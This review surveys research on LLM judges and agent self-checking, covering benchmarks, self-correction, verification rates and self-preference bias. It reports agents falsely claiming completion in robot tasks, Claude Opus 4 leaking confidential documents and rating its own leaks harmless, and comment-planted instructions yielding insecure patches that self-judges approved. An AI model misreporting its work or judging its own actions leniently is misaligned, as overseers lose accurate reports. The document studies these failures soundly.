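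The prompt for the logical consistency judge reserves the top score for runs in which every statement is "directly supported by and traceable to previous data, instructions, or content". For every problem it reports, the judge must cite the span, which is a numbered entry in the run record, such as a model call or a tool call. In an example from the prompt, an agent planned to look up a statistic about women in computer science but instead based its answer on a figure it recalled from memory. No search result in the record supports the figure, so the judge should flag the claim even if it is true.

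This method could catch the false email about order 4417, because the payment reply doesn't support it. It would miss a claim based on a false or incomplete reply, such as a total calculated from half of a sales table.

Jia and colleagues tested the judges on runs of a research agent in which human experts had already marked the errors. On 59 test runs with 281 errors, the judges together found 95 percent of the errors and cited the right span for 86 percent. A single judge with a general prompt found 55 percent and cited the right span for 49 percent. According to the paper's first version, the judges together found all 129 of the most serious errors but only 46 of the 57 minor ones. All the judges used Claude Sonnet 4.

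Several specialised judges have more chances than one general judge to find an error, but also to raise a false alarm. Precision ranged from 88 percent for the tool-calling judge to 37 percent for the plan-quality judge, with the logical-consistency judge at 76 percent. Jia and colleagues believe the true figures are higher, because the experts missed some real errors that the judges found. The 95 percent figure also depends on who decides whether a judge found an error. Human reviewers credited the tool-calling judge with finding 97 percent of the errors, while a stricter automated grader credited it with 79 percent for the same prompt.

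The judges' agreement with people on a three-level score was 88 percent for logical consistency and 86 percent for following the plan, but only 36 percent for efficiency. Jia and colleagues suspect that the efficiency judge sometimes marked runs down for unrelated problems. On 17 runs of Snowflake's own data agent, agreement averaged 82 percent across two judges.

The framework also has a judge for whether the agent met the user's goal, but the comparison with human scores leaves it out. The results therefore support using the other judges to find and locate errors in a record. They don't measure how often a judge is right about completion, and a run can be efficient and consistent without meeting the user's goal.

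### What access to the environment adds

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse judges do when they read only the record. The benchmark has 516 labelled results from web research, file and database work, and office programs. For the file, database and office tasks, they rebuilt the final state of each run so that a judge with tools could open the files or query the database. For web research, the judge could search for evidence.

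Judges with tools had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.72, or 0.13 higher than judges that only read the record. For cost reasons, only GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting and DeepSeek V3.2 received tools. The judges without tools included stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All of these models date from 2025. Even with access to the state, judges made many errors because they still had to decide what to check and interpret what they found.

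## Do agents find their own errors when they can run checks?

The agent that did the work usually has the same access to the environment as the judges with tools in AJ-Bench, so it could check the result itself. After the report on order 4417, the software can ask the model to reread its work and confirm that the job is complete, or the agent can query the payment provider for the refund's current status. Only the query can return information that isn't already in the model's context.

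### Rereading without new evidence

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for rereading, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these papers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

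GPT-4's score on the school maths problems of GSM8K rose from 95.5 to 97.5 percent when the correct answers were used to decide when it should stop revising. Without that help, its score fell to 91.5 percent after one round of review and 89.0 percent after two. GPT-3.5's score fell further on a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one round. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right, and that asking them to look for problems pushed them towards a different answer.

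Those models are now old, but later work explains when the same thing still happens. Let *A* be the share of first answers that are right, *R* the share of wrong answers that rereading repairs, and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a single-author preprint, writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − *A*)*R* − *AH*.

Rereading therefore raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy *A* is below *R*/(*R* + *H*), where *R* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *H* is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. On a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35 percent of its wrong answers and changed 5.4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, so the threshold was about 87 percent. The model lost accuracy because it had started at 89 percent. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B changed 19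 percent of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained 25.5 points, because it had started at only 17 percent.

Zhang tested 29 open models in all. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Only two of these 82 results could be checked against full records, so the individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

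Rereading works much better on some tasks than on others. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included a logic puzzle in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a formula comes out true. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Across five models, rereading removed an average of 66 percent of errors on this task and never turned more than 2.1 percent of all answers from right to wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reread its answers to expert-level exam questions, it corrected 10.6 percent of all answers but made 9.3 percent wrong, for almost no net gain.

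On the logic puzzle, the second look is effectively a test the model can carry out in text. An agent with a command line can test many more kinds of work.

### Replaying the first complete solution

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such tests work. Ten models each attempted the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench2.1 three times, which gave 2,669 usable runs. They all ran in Terminus-2, a simple agent program whose basic prompt doesn't tell them to verify a finished solution.

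A run record may show that the agent's tests passed, but it doesn't show whether the work was correct at that moment. The benchmark's final score doesn't settle this either, because the agent may have changed the work after the tests. Luo and colleagues therefore reconstructed the earlier state:

1. Three model judges read the record and located the earliest tool call after which a complete solution existed, meaning one that the agent could have submitted.
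2. The judges classified the first round of checks after that point as showing an error, showing no error, or unresolved. The round ended when the agent began a repair.
3. Software repeated the agent's commands in a fresh environment up to the chosen tool call, then ran the official evaluator. This produced a valid result in 2,498 of 2,549 attempts.

Each run then has three values: *y*_c for whether the first complete solution was correct, *z* for the outcome of the agent's own checks, and *y*_f for whether the final solution was correct. In one task, the agent had to supply a missing proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in a language whose compiler checks proofs. The agent filled in both gaps, and the replay showed that this solution was wrong (*y*_c = 0). The agent ran the compiler, which rejected one line (*z* = error). It corrected the line, the proof compiled, and the official evaluator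 accepted it (*y*_f = 1).

The metrics follow from these values. The means in the table are averages of the ten models' rates.

| Metric | Definition | Mean | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | P(agent runs a check, given a complete solution) | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Verification outcome rate | P(*z* is not unresolved, given a check) | 99.36% | 98.78–100% |
| Error detection rate | P(*z* = error, given *y*_c = 0) | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
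| Error-signal precision | P(*y*_c = 0, given *z* = error) | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Correct pass rate | P(*z* = no error, given *y*_c = 1) | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Verification pass reliability | P(*y*_c = 1, given *z* = no error) | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Repair success rate | P(*y*_f = 1, given *y*_c = 0 and *z* = error) | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

Agents almost always checked their work, and when a check showed an error, there nearly always was one. But the checks missed almost four in ten wrong solutions, and about half of the solutions that passed were wrong. A pass was still some evidence that a solution was correct, because on average only 32 percent of first solutions were. How much a pass means depends on that starting rate.

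### How to read the detection and repair rates

The broad definition of a check includes any command that gathers evidence about at least one requirement, so an agent that lists a directory and finds the expected file has "passed". The figures don't separate superficial checks like this from thorough tests, and some of the wrong solutions that passed may have had only a superficial check.

The definition of a detected error is also generous. The judges had instructions to record an error whenever the output contradicted a requirement, even if the agent overlooked the contradiction. The 61.43 percent therefore measures how often the first checks exposed an error, and the agents may have noticed fewer. They may never have noticed some of the errors they failed to repair.

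However, an error that survives the first round may still be fixed later. Accuracy rose by 25.4 points on average between the first complete solution and the end of the run. Multiplying each model's published rates suggests that repairs of errors exposed in the first round account for only about 18 of those points. Most of the rest must come from wrong solutions that had passed or had no usable check, but that the agent later improved.

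The stronger models exposed a smaller share of their errors but repaired more of those they exposed. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 50 percent of its wrong solutions, compared with 70 percent for the small Qwen3.5-9B, but GPT-5.5 repaired 75 percent of the exposed errors and Qwen only 24 percent. Detection was probably higher for the weak model because more of its mistakes cause an immediate crash, while the mistakes left in a strong model's work are harder to find. Each model checked only its own solutions, so the detection rates can't be used to rank the models as testers.

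Luo and colleagues also found that repair success and final accuracy were correlated across the ten models (*r* = 0.98). This correlation is less informative than it looks because repaired solutions count towards final accuracy, and a more capable model is likely to do well on both measures.

All these figures depend on the model judges' labels. On 20 runs whose labels a person had reviewed and corrected, the three judges were right 77 to 87 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues used a majority vote, which may be more accurate, but they don't report its accuracy. The reviewed labels also didn't cover the exact location of the first complete solution, and all three judges agreed on that location in only 74 percent of runs. If the judges chose the wrong tool call, the software replayed the wrong state. The large gap between the reliability of errors and passes would probably remain despite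 some mislabelling, but the method isn't precise enough to justify reporting the figures to decimal places.

### Why a self-written test can miss the error

One of Luo and colleagues' examples is a script that waits for a PostgreSQL database to start and then runs a given command. The database's address comes as a single line of text that contains the host, the port and the database name. The agent wrote its own small parser to split this line. Before finishing, it tried an address that included an explicit port, and got this reply:

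```
database "db:5432" does not exist
```

The parser had mistaken the host and port for the database name. The agent replaced the parser with an existing database library and tested the script again.

The agent caught the error here because it tried an address that its parser couldn't handle. If it had tested only the kind of address it had in mind when it wrote the parser, the test would probably have passed, because both would have relied on the same wrong assumption. The planner that reads "refund" as "store credit" and then checks the store balance makes the same kind of mistake.

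Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models on three sets of programming tasks. They had each model write ten solutions per task, then kept one faulty solution that was hard to expose. Tests that the model wrote after the faulty code detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests it wrote from the task description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't remove the difference. Both rates are low partly because the study used faults that were hard to expose, so the difference between them matters more than either rate alone.

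A model can miss an error because it reads the faulty code as a description of what the program should do. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a model that treated a bug as intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it, so a correct program would fail the test.

Writing the tests first keeps a model from copying expected outputs from its code, but it still has to work out the correct outputs itself. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared two ways of making tests. When models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, their solutions' accuracy was up to 40 percent higher on these tests than on the official ones. When models wrote only the inputs and a correct reference program supplied the outputs, the difference was at most 5 percent. Wrong expected outputs therefore seem to be the larger problem, although the inputs may also have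 differed between the two methods. The models' own tests still caught some errors.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models that derived the expected outputs from a plain-language description detected more faults, but their tests still needed human review.

Agents that write more tests don't necessarily solve more tasks. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4 percent of the tasks and solved 71.8 percent, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent. The researchers also changed the prompt for four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 of 500, which could be chance.

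The study counted only new test files, so it doesn't show that checking is useless. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out the code directly. The new test files contained more print statements than assertions. A printed value can help an agent understand a program, but the agent has to notice for itself if the value is wrong.

### Training a model to check its own attempts

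Luo and colleagues also tried to train small models to check their work better. A common way to improve a small model is distillation, in which it learns to imitate a stronger model, the teacher. If the teacher does the whole task, the small model sees how to check the teacher's solutions, whose mistakes may differ from its own.

In their method, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation, the small model (the student) works until it has a complete solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same environment with instructions to test the solution, repair any defect and test again. It must not take a check's expected result from the code being tested, because the check would then share the code's assumptions. The researchers kept only runs that the official evaluator accepted, removed the special instructions, and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's part, with the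 student's own attempt serving only as context.

The table compares three students before training, after training on complete teacher runs, and after training with the new method. Both methods used the same tasks, about 7,500 for each student.

| Benchmark and student | Before training | Complete teacher runs | Teacher checks student's attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench2.1, Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
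| TerminalBench2.1, Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| TerminalBench2.1, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-27B | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The gains on TerminalBench2.1 were 9.7 to 16.9 points. All the training tasks were terminal tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, training on complete teacher runs made every student worse, while the new method did little harm or helped slightly.

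The researchers also trained the 9B student on attempts by four models, and the same teacher checked all the attempts. The student solved 33.3 percent of tasks after training on its own attempts and 29.2 percent after training on the teacher's. Attempts by two larger Qwen models gave results in between, but these varied so much from run to run that the order isn't certain.

Of the 12.7-point average gain, 7.2 points came from work after the first complete solution. The other 5.5 came from better first solutions, even though the training covered only what followed them. These figures count finished tasks and don't separate detecting an error from repairing it, so they can't show whether a pass reported by a trained model is more trustworthy than before training. The teacher isn't a reliable checker either, since its first checks exposed only 54 percent of the errors in its own runs. The evaluator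 removed runs that ended in a wrong solution, but a run with a weak check would stay in the training data if the student's solution was already correct.

### Evidence the agent already had

In the terminal study, many checks showed no sign of the error, but in robot control a camera image may show the failure clearly. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng et al., 2026) tested two agents, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running on GPT-6 Astra, on 30 manipulation tasks, such as setting up dominoes to topple in a chain or finding a counterfeit coin with a balance. Each agent had to declare when it had finished, and a separate program scored the result from the objects' recorded positions without telling the agent the score.

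The simulated tests covered 13 ways of controlling the robot. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1 percent of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9 percent. Overall, 26.0 percent of Claude Code's completion claims were false, compared with 21.8 percent of Codex's.

Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh context, the task and the last camera images the agent received before claiming success. This judge identified 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's as false. It also confirmed 95.4 and 98.7 percent of their true claims, respectively. In one domino task, Codex reported that it had built the chain but mentioned in the same message that a domino had fallen over. The judge detected the fallen domino and concluded that the chain was broken.

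Codex runs on the same model as the judge, so the model could recognise most of these failures from images already in the agent's context, but the agent didn't use that evidence. Similarly, the agent handling order 4417 didn't use the word "pending" in the payment reply. It couldn't have used the bank's refusal, which came two days later.

The results cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks whose final images don't show the outcome well, such as playing a tune on a xylophone, because the judge rejected many correct runs of them. A verifier would need other evidence for these tasks, such as a recording of the notes. They also left out one task that neither agent solved. The share of false claims that a fresh judge could catch across all 30 tasks is therefore unknown.

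It is also unclear why the judge did better. It had a fresh context, a single explicit question to answer and no long record of earlier work to read. Bai and colleagues didn't ask the agent the same question in its original context just before it finished. The agent may also have favored its own output, but this experiment can't separate that from the other differences.

If evidence of the error is in the record, having a fresh judge reread it takes one model call and may be enough. If the agent never tested the broken part, a fresh judge can at best point out that nobody checked it, and someone still has to run the test.

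Checking individual actions did little to reduce false claims of completion in the robot tasks. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether each grasp and placement had worked, which agreed with human labels 89 percent of the time. Without reports from these checks, Claude Code claimed completion in 14 of 16 failed episodes (87.5 percent). It did so in 13 of 16 (81.2 percent) when the software reported failed actions to it, and in 15 of 20 (75.0 percent) when the software also retried them. Each setup had only 60 episodes, and the last share is lower only because more episodes failed. A robot can place every domino successfully and still leave a gap that stops the chain, which a check of each placement would not find.

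## Does it matter if the judge comes from the same model family?

In Bai and colleagues' robot tests, the fresh judge ran on the same model as Codex and caught a larger share of Codex's false claims than of Claude Code's. This is evidence against the idea that a model always judges its own work leniently. It doesn't show that the model judges itself more strictly, because the two agents failed in different ways.

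Suppose the agent handling order 4417 and its judge run on the same model, or on two models from one developer. The judge can then misjudge the agent's work for four reasons.

| Mechanism | Example | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The judge overrates the customer email because its own model wrote it | A different model as judge |
| Family preference | The judge overrates an email by a smaller model from the same developer | A judge from another developer |
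| Self-attribution | The judge accepts the refund call because it appears in the conversation as the judge's own earlier turn | The same judge in a fresh context |
| Shared errors | Agent and judge both take "refund" to mean store credit | The shop's policy, or a judge that reads the word differently |

Self-preference, family preference and self-attribution are favouritism because the verdict depends on who did the work or who appears to have done it. A shared error is different because a judge that wrongly accepts store credit would accept it from any agent.

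A judge can therefore show no leniency toward its own model family on average and still miss that family's mistakes. Suppose an agent handles 100 refund requests and meets the goal in 80. In 10 of the other runs it gave store credit, and in 10 it stopped after an error message. A judge from the same family rejects the 10 runs that stopped but passes the 10 store-credit runs, because it also counts store credit as a refund. It also wrongly rejects 10 successful runs because it judges the emails too short. It passes 80 runs in total, the same number that succeeded, so a study comparing its pass rate with the true success rate would find no leniency.

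### Same-family critiques of agents' steps

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from the agent's own model family with judges from another family, using single steps from agents' runs. Two agents worked on τ-bench's retail tasks, one using OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B and the other Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B. The judges were GPT-OSS-120B, at low and high reasoning effort, and the same Qwen3-235B model. Each judge received the list of tools, the conversation up to a given step and the step itself, then decided whether the step contained an error and explained why. Three professional annotators checked the errors the judges reported.

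No judge flagged its own family's steps significantly less often than the other family's. But both judge models flagged the GPT-OSS agent more often. If that agent really made more mistakes, a GPT judge that was lenient toward it could still have flagged it more than the Qwen3 agent.

The annotators' counts allow a fairer comparison, because all judges of the same agent had the same errors to find. "Real errors" in the table are steps where the annotators agreed that something was wrong, even if the judge explained it badly.

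| Judge | GPT-OSS agent: real errors | GPT-OSS agent: false alarms | Qwen3 agent: real errors | Qwen3 agent: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 195 | 23 | 119 | 38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 130 | 89 | 115 | 91 |
| Qwen3 | 105 | 12 | 77 | 10 |

If judges were lenient toward their own model family, the Qwen3 judge would find fewer errors relative to the GPT judge on the Qwen3 agent than on the GPT-OSS agent. Compared with the high-effort GPT judge, it found 54 percent as many errors on the GPT-OSS agent and 65 percent as many on the Qwen3 agent, the opposite of that pattern. Compared with the low-effort GPT judge, it found 81 percent as many on the GPT-OSS agent and 67 percent as many on the Qwen3 agent. The counts therefore show no consistent family leniency. Reasoning effort made a much clearer difference, since the high-effort GPT judge found more real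 errors on both agents than the low-effort one and raised far fewer false alarms.

However, Counsel can't reveal errors that the judges share, because the annotators reviewed only steps that a judge had flagged. A mistake that every judge missed was never counted. The judges also couldn't see what happened after each step, so they weren't deciding whether the agent had met its goal.

### Pairing judges with planners

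In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) tried every pairing of four models as judge and planner. They started with written action sequences from 100 episodes of people doing household tasks. The judge read the goal and the sequence, then listed actions to remove and actions that were missing. For example, it might list for removal a step that switches off a microwave before anyone has turned it on. The planner made the changes and the judge read the new version, for up to five rounds.

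The table gives each judge's F1 score for finding errors, in percent.

| Judge | Planner: GPT o4-mini | Planner: DeepSeek-R1 | Planner: Gemini 2.5 | Planner: Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 89.0 | 84.7 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.5 | 80.9 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 93.9 | 92.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.5 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 81.6 |

Three of the four judges did best with their own model as planner, while Llama did worst with its own. On average, same-model pairs scored only 1.1 points higher than mixed pairs. The choice of judge mattered far more, with average scores ranging from 78.7 for DeepSeek-R1 to 92.0 for Gemini 2.5. For each of the other three planners, Gemini was a better judge than the planner's own model.

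This is only indirect evidence about self-judgement. People produced the original sequences, and 62 percent of them needed no changes after the first round, so the judge seldom assessed much that its own model had written. The judge also had no access to the simulated home. It assessed whether a list of actions made sense for the goal, and a sensible list can still fail when a robot carries it out.

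The paper's headline figures of up to 90 percent recall and 100 percent precision also come from different pairings. The judge with 90 percent recall had 80 percent precision. The judge with 100 percent precision found at most 68 percent of the errors, so it would be risky to use as a check on completion.

### Work that appears as the judge's own

Developers often ask an agent to check its work in the next message of the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects the verdict. In the main experiment, a model wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests determined which patches were correct.

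The judge rated the same patch under three conditions. In a fresh context, the user's message presented the patch as a proposed solution. In the other two conditions, the patch was in the model's own output, either in its previous reply or earlier in the same reply. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, it separated correct from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous reply and to 0.89 when it was in the same reply, mainly because ratings rose more for wrong patches than for correct ones.

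The effect seems to occur only when the judge wrote the work and the work appears in the judge's own turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches in formats that presented them as its own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. That comparison involves two different judges, but in tests across many pairs of models, the shifts were also largest when a model rated its own output. Telling the judge who had written a patch made little difference. A given model's average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether it was told "you wrote this", "another model wrote this" or nothing.

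In other tests, with more serious consequences, Khullar and colleagues placed instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the judge's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when they appeared as its own action. Ratings shifted in the opposite direction five to ten times less often. Letting a reasoning model think for longer didn't consistently reduce the bias.

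These results may explain part of the gap between Codex and the fresh judge in the robot tests, since Codex assessed its work within its own conversation. But Khullar and colleagues mostly studied single actions, and they don't know how the effect develops over a long run. Also, the failures in the patch test were probably easy to recognise. Advani's judges, which read whole customer-service runs, never scored above 0.64, so their accuracy had much less room to fall.

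The study also shows how a developer can overestimate a judge. A judge may reach an AUROC of 0.99 on stored examples from other models but do worse when it later rates its own work in the same conversation. The test should use work that the judge's own model produced, in the format the finished system will use.

### Telling favouritism from quality

A model that gives its own answers high scores may be biased, or its answers may be better. To separate the two, a study needs some other measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models then judged all the answers. Three people also rated each answer on up to six dimensions, such as completeness and factual correctness. The researchers then fitted this regression:

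*S̃* = *α* + *δ* + *βS* + *γ* · own + *λ* · family + *η* + *ε*

The terms have these meanings:

- *S̃* is the score that the judge gives an answer on one dimension.
- *α* is a constant shared by all judges.
- *δ* is how generous this judge is to every model.
- *S* is the average human score for the same answer, and *β* is how closely the judge's scores follow it.
- "own" is 1 if the judge's model wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so *γ* measures self-preference.
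- "family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so *λ* measures family preference.
- *η* is a fixed shift for each dimension, in case judges are stricter than people about, say, conciseness.
- *ε* is whatever the other terms don't explain.

Suppose *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25 and the other constants are zero. Two answers each have a human score of 0.5. The judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own, and the difference of 0.25 is self-preference. Without the human scores, a weak model's bias could go unnoticed, because the extra points might only raise the scores of its poor answers to match those of other models' better answers.

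GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Many of the effects were small, but so were the differences in quality. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and the bias of around 0.02 was about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

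The method depends on the human scores. If people score a certain style higher than the judge does, the difference can wrongly appear in the regression as bias towards or against the judge's own model. Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores from models outside the family in question, and the main results held. For agents, a researcher could replace *S* with the result of a state check, which depends less on taste.

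Even if *S* were perfect, the regression wouldn't test for shared errors. The judge that passed every store-credit run could have *γ* and *λ* equal to zero, because its false passes and false rejections cancel out. Its mistakes would then be included in *ε*, which the method treats as noise.

### A fairer comparison between families

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, controlled for answer quality in a different way. Judges from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers by models from the same four families, but no judge rated its own answers. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements in total.

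Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average support that judge family *j* gives to answers from family *c*, where 1 means that *c* always wins and 0.5 means that it wins half the time. How much more a judge supports its own family than the others is a poor measure of bias here, because it mostly reflects how strong each family's answers were. Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, which is mostly why the Qwen judge looks heavily biased by this measure, at 16 points, and the Yi judge looks neutral.

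Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and change the judge. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers a support of 0.497, while the other judges gave the same answers 0.421. The Yi judge therefore favoured its family by 7.6 points, even though its score looks neutral on its own. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other judges gave them 0.544, also a difference of 7.6 points. The Gemma judge favoured its family by 8.4 points and the Llama judge by 3.4, and the average across the four was 6.7.

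Part of the preference may come from familiarity. The judges' models assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family as to text from other families. Controlling for how predictable each text was to the judge's model reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. This doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference, since a third factor could make a text both predictable and appealing to the judge.

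The judges in this study were unreliable in other ways. When the same two answers appeared in reverse order, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4 percent of cases. Where two human annotators agreed on a verdict, the panel matched it 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 42.1 percent for always choosing the most common label. The study is evidence of a family preference in these models, but they are several generations old, and the effect may differ in size in current judges.

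### Results that disagree

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that many judges favor other models' answers over their own. They tested 20 models on 100 everyday prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25.

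Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The bias is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs against a baseline of 43.4, a bias of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3 percent against a baseline of 42.2, a bias of −23 points. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured others, and three had a bias close to zero.

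The baseline leaves some doubt about what these numbers mean, because it measures how often the judge makes a stable choice between two other models' answers, not how much other judges like the judge's own answers. If most judges prefer LongCat's answers to supposedly equal ones, the two scoring models may have underrated LongCat's. Awuni and colleagues' comparison, which keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge, would settle this.

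Some of the negative results also come from judges that rarely chose the same answer when the order of the pair was swapped. DeepSeek-R1's baseline of 10.5 percent implies that it did so for only about 21 percent of pairs, because either answer in a pair can be the one counted, so its bias of −10 points is weak evidence of whether it is fair.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a single-author preprint, found no detectable preference among judges for their own model's text. It reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a person's description and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had written the descriptions, so for each kind of item, every model judged its own descriptions as well as the other four models'. After allowing for how attractive each model's text was and how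 much each judge liked model-written text, judges chose their own model's text 1.9 points more often than expected (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6).

The experiment could reliably detect only preferences of about 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one may exist. Only one vendor had two models in the experiment, so the result is uninformative about model families. The judges also always chose between a model's text and a person's. Awuni and colleagues' judges chose between texts from two models, where a slight preference for familiar text is more likely to decide the outcome.

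Some judges in these studies favour their own model or family on open-ended text, while others show no such preference or favour other models, so self-preference is unlikely to be universal. None of the four text studies tested whether an agent had met a goal, so a developer can't use their figures to estimate how often a judge will pass an agent run that failed.

### Errors that judge and agent share

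Żatuchin's data also show why a judge from another family may not help. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77 to 95 percent of cases, while human judges did so in 36 percent. Taste in product descriptions has no right answer, so this is a shared preference, not strictly an error. But if it were an error, replacing one of these judges with another would not have corrected it.

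Shared preferences can also affect factual questions. Żatuchin applied the same analysis to an experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using two passages, one found by a search and one written by one of the four models. Here the models did lean towards passages they had written themselves, by 0.148 more on the experiment's scale than towards passages by others. The evidence is weak because there were only four models, and the *p*-value of 0.042 is the lowest the test can produce with that number. The estimated effect for other models in the same family was about as large, but too uncertain to rule out chance.

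A model's own passage usually repeats what the model already believes, so this experiment can't separate a preference for familiar writing from agreement with the content. A planner is in the same situation when it reads "refund" as "store credit" and then finds the same reading in the executor's report. The product descriptions didn't have this problem, because the human and the model described the same item from the same facts.

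Andrade and colleagues also found agreement bias when the judge and agent came from different model families. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Kohli for the finding that correlated errors between models reduce the effective diversity of a panel of judges, and a 2025 paper by Goel and colleagues for the finding that judges favour models that behave like them, whatever their origin. If similar behaviour is what matters, knowing who developed a judge gives only a rough idea of whether it will miss an agent's mistakes.

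A developer can measure shared errors by running at least two agents from different model families and using a state check to find which runs failed. A judge from each family then reads all the failed runs. If both judges pass about as many of agent A's failures as agent B's, family makes little difference. If each judge passes more failures from its own family, even in a fresh context with the agent's prose removed, shared errors are a likely cause. Overall accuracy would not reveal this, because two judges can have the same false-pass rate but miss different runs.

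### What a different judge can fix

Of the remedies with good evidence, giving the judge a fresh context takes the fewest resources. In Khullar and colleagues' patch test, it avoided the entire loss in accuracy, and that result is relevant here because passing a project's tests is close to meeting a goal. The robot tests judged whole tasks but didn't compare fresh and shared contexts. Asking a follow-up question in the agent's own conversation takes less compute because the model has already processed the record, but this saving is a poor reason to accept more false passes. A fresh context can't help if the judge misreads the request in the same way as the agent.

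Hiding the author's name probably achieves little, since stating it barely changed the ratings of insecure patches, and the style of the text would still be familiar to the judge. Żatuchin reports that Chen and colleagues reduced self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in one style. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and chose the winner by majority. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5 percent in judges that had been strongly biased. Both results concern text quality, and rewriting an agent's run record carries an added risk because a smoother version of the payment reply might lose the word "pending". Removing the agent's commentary and leaving the tool output untouched would be safer.

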